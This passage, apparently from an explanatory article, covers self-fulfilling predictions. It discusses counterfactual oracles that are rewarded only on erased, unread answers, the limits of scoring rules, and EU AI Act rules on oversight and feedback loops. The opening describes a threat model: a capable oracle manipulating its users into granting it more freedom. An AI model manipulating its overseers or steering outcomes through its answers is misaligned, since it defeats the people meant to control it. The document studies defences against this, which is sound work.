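Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove this incentive. An oracle is an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. They assume the worst case, an oracle so capable that it could manipulate its users into giving it more freedom if it had any reason to. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

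1. Someone asks about a quantity that people can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle produces an answer, and a random draw decides whether to hide it.
3. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. Otherwise the oracle gets no reward and is switched off, and only then do people read the answer.

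Armstrong and O'Rourke call hiding the oracle's answer an erasure. If *E* is the erasure, *F* the quantity the oracle predicts and *o* its answer, the oracle's reward is *S*(*F*, *o*) when *E* happens and zero otherwise, where *S* is a proper scoring rule. The best answer is therefore E(*F* | *E*), the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. Since an unread answer can't affect *F*, the oracle can't gain anything by choosing a self-fulfilling answer.

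In the bank example, suppose the chance of a run is 5% if nobody reads a forecast. On the occasions that count towards the reward, an answer of 100% has an expected squared error of 0.95, compared with 0.0475 for an answer of 5%. Announcing 100% would cause a run, but only on occasions when the reward is zero whatever the system answers.

Erasing an answer, like keeping a holdout group for a score, provides training data from outcomes that the prediction hasn't influenced. For influenza, the oracle would answer 10%, the untreated risk, rather than the self-consistent 7.1%. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) similarly notes that, in general, people who ask about future dangers want predictions that will turn out to be self-negating.

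For other purposes, the answer may be the wrong number. If the newspaper publishes the oracle's 5%, the actual chance of a run becomes 8.5%. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured such a gap in an experiment with 26 fictional companies. A small neural network learned to predict their profits from erased answers. Once people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have earned 6, the network correctly predicted 6, but publication raised the profit to 7.8. Its error on unread answers fell to zero, while its error on published ones did not. (The prediction that would have come true for this company is 10.5.)

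*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that people always know they will read the answer they asked for, so an answer that assumes they won't read it describes the wrong situation whenever beliefs affect the outcome. The objection is right for the manager planning hospital beds, but less convincing for someone who needs to know the risk without treatment to decide whom to warn.

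The method also has practical costs:

- People lose the erased answers, some of which they may have needed.
- The oracle learns only from erasures. If these happen 1% of the time, 500 training examples take about 50,000 questions.
- Someone must be able to check the outcome after an erasure. If the question is whether a treatment works, people have to test the treatment even though they never saw the answer.
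- Nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If they did, the first oracle's best answer would take into account how people respond to the second one's.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a system that erases answers only in the model it uses for planning, so no real answers are lost. But its answers can be only as accurate as that model's predictions of what happens when nobody reads them. Real erasures would have tested those predictions.

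*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a simpler version, in which a coin toss decides whether people read an answer or reward it, but never both. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the actual world beside a world in which no one reads the answer. The reward depends only on the world without a reader, so the answer's effects on the actual world cannot increase the reward.

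### Can a better scoring rule do the same?

A scoring rule that rewarded only self-consistent forecasts, meaning those that come true once people have responded to them, would let people read every answer. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where the highest-scoring forecast isn't self-consistent, even if people respond only weakly and exactly one forecast would come true. Under fairly mild conditions on how people respond, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent if it lies strictly between 0% and 100%.

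They also limit how far the highest-scoring forecast can be from the truth. If *G*(*p*) is the expected score of a correct forecast *p*, the gap between the published and the actual probabilities is at most

*L*_f × *L*_G / γ

where *L*_f measures how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast, *L*_G is the steepest slope of *G*, and γ is a lower limit on how sharply *G* curves. If people barely react, the gap is small. In simulations with squared error, gaps of more than five to ten percentage points were common.

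For yes-or-no questions, the rule's designer can make the gap as small as desired by choosing a *G* that curves sharply relative to its slope, if there is a limit on how strongly people respond. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is impossible with three or more possible outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs rules for yes-or-no questions that avoid this in a model that includes audits.

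Even a self-consistent forecaster can choose the worse of two forecasts that would both come true. With squared error, 10% and 90% score equally well in the bank example. The designer could break the tie with a *G* that falls as the predicted risk rises, so that a correct 10% scores higher than a correct 90%. But someone would have to know beforehand which outcome is better, and the designer would be using the rule to steer people on purpose. The counterfactual oracle needs no tie-break because it has only one best answer.

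Ordinary retraining doesn't reward this kind of steering. Oesterheld and colleagues show that retraining, no-regret learning and prediction markets all lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or nearly so. In the bank example, a self-consistent forecast could still be 90%.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers human oversight and feedback loops in separate articles. Both articles apply to high-risk systems, including those banks use to judge whether people are creditworthy.

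Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

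Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

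An override that satisfies Article 14 may do nothing about the feedback loop that Article 15(4) addresses, as when the doctor vaccinated the breathless patient. The scope of Article 15(4) is also unclear. A score that developers refit every five years may not count as a system that continues to learn. The article addresses biased outputs, whereas the influenza score distorts later data because it is accurate and people act on it. The article doesn't mention holdout groups or any other specific remedy.

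The approval process may matter as much as the article. In 2023, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues wrote that the EU treated every update of a medical risk model as a new score that needed approval, while American regulators were moving towards letting developers update models without new approval each time. They worried that the American approach could let errors from retraining go unnoticed. Requiring a new approval at least gives a regulator a chance to ask whose outcomes the developers used.

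On oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has published practical advice that it says is not a legal interpretation. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) takes four conditions from work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have:

- a way to intervene and override the system;
- the information needed to judge its output;
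- the freedom to disagree with it;
- intentions that fit the role, such as preventing harm.

A formal right to override an algorithm can fail. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that got different amounts of help. Advisers could change its decisions, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some managers discouraged or banned this. In a European Commission experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, participants were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their company's interests first. Overrides made to serve those interests could add the company's bias to the next training set.

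EDPS recommends regular outside audits of the people who oversee a system as well as the system itself. One audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether the officers agreed with the tool or deferred to it. EDPS suggests that overseers sometimes record their own judgment before they see the system's, which would help distinguish agreement from deference.

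Another of its examples partly solves the problem of testing reviewers without endangering anyone. Airport scanners can insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tell screeners whether they caught them. This measures how many threats screeners notice and keeps their attention from fading when real threats are rare. A hospital could similarly insert invented patients with deliberately wrong scores, but the developers would have to remove those patients from the records before the next retraining.
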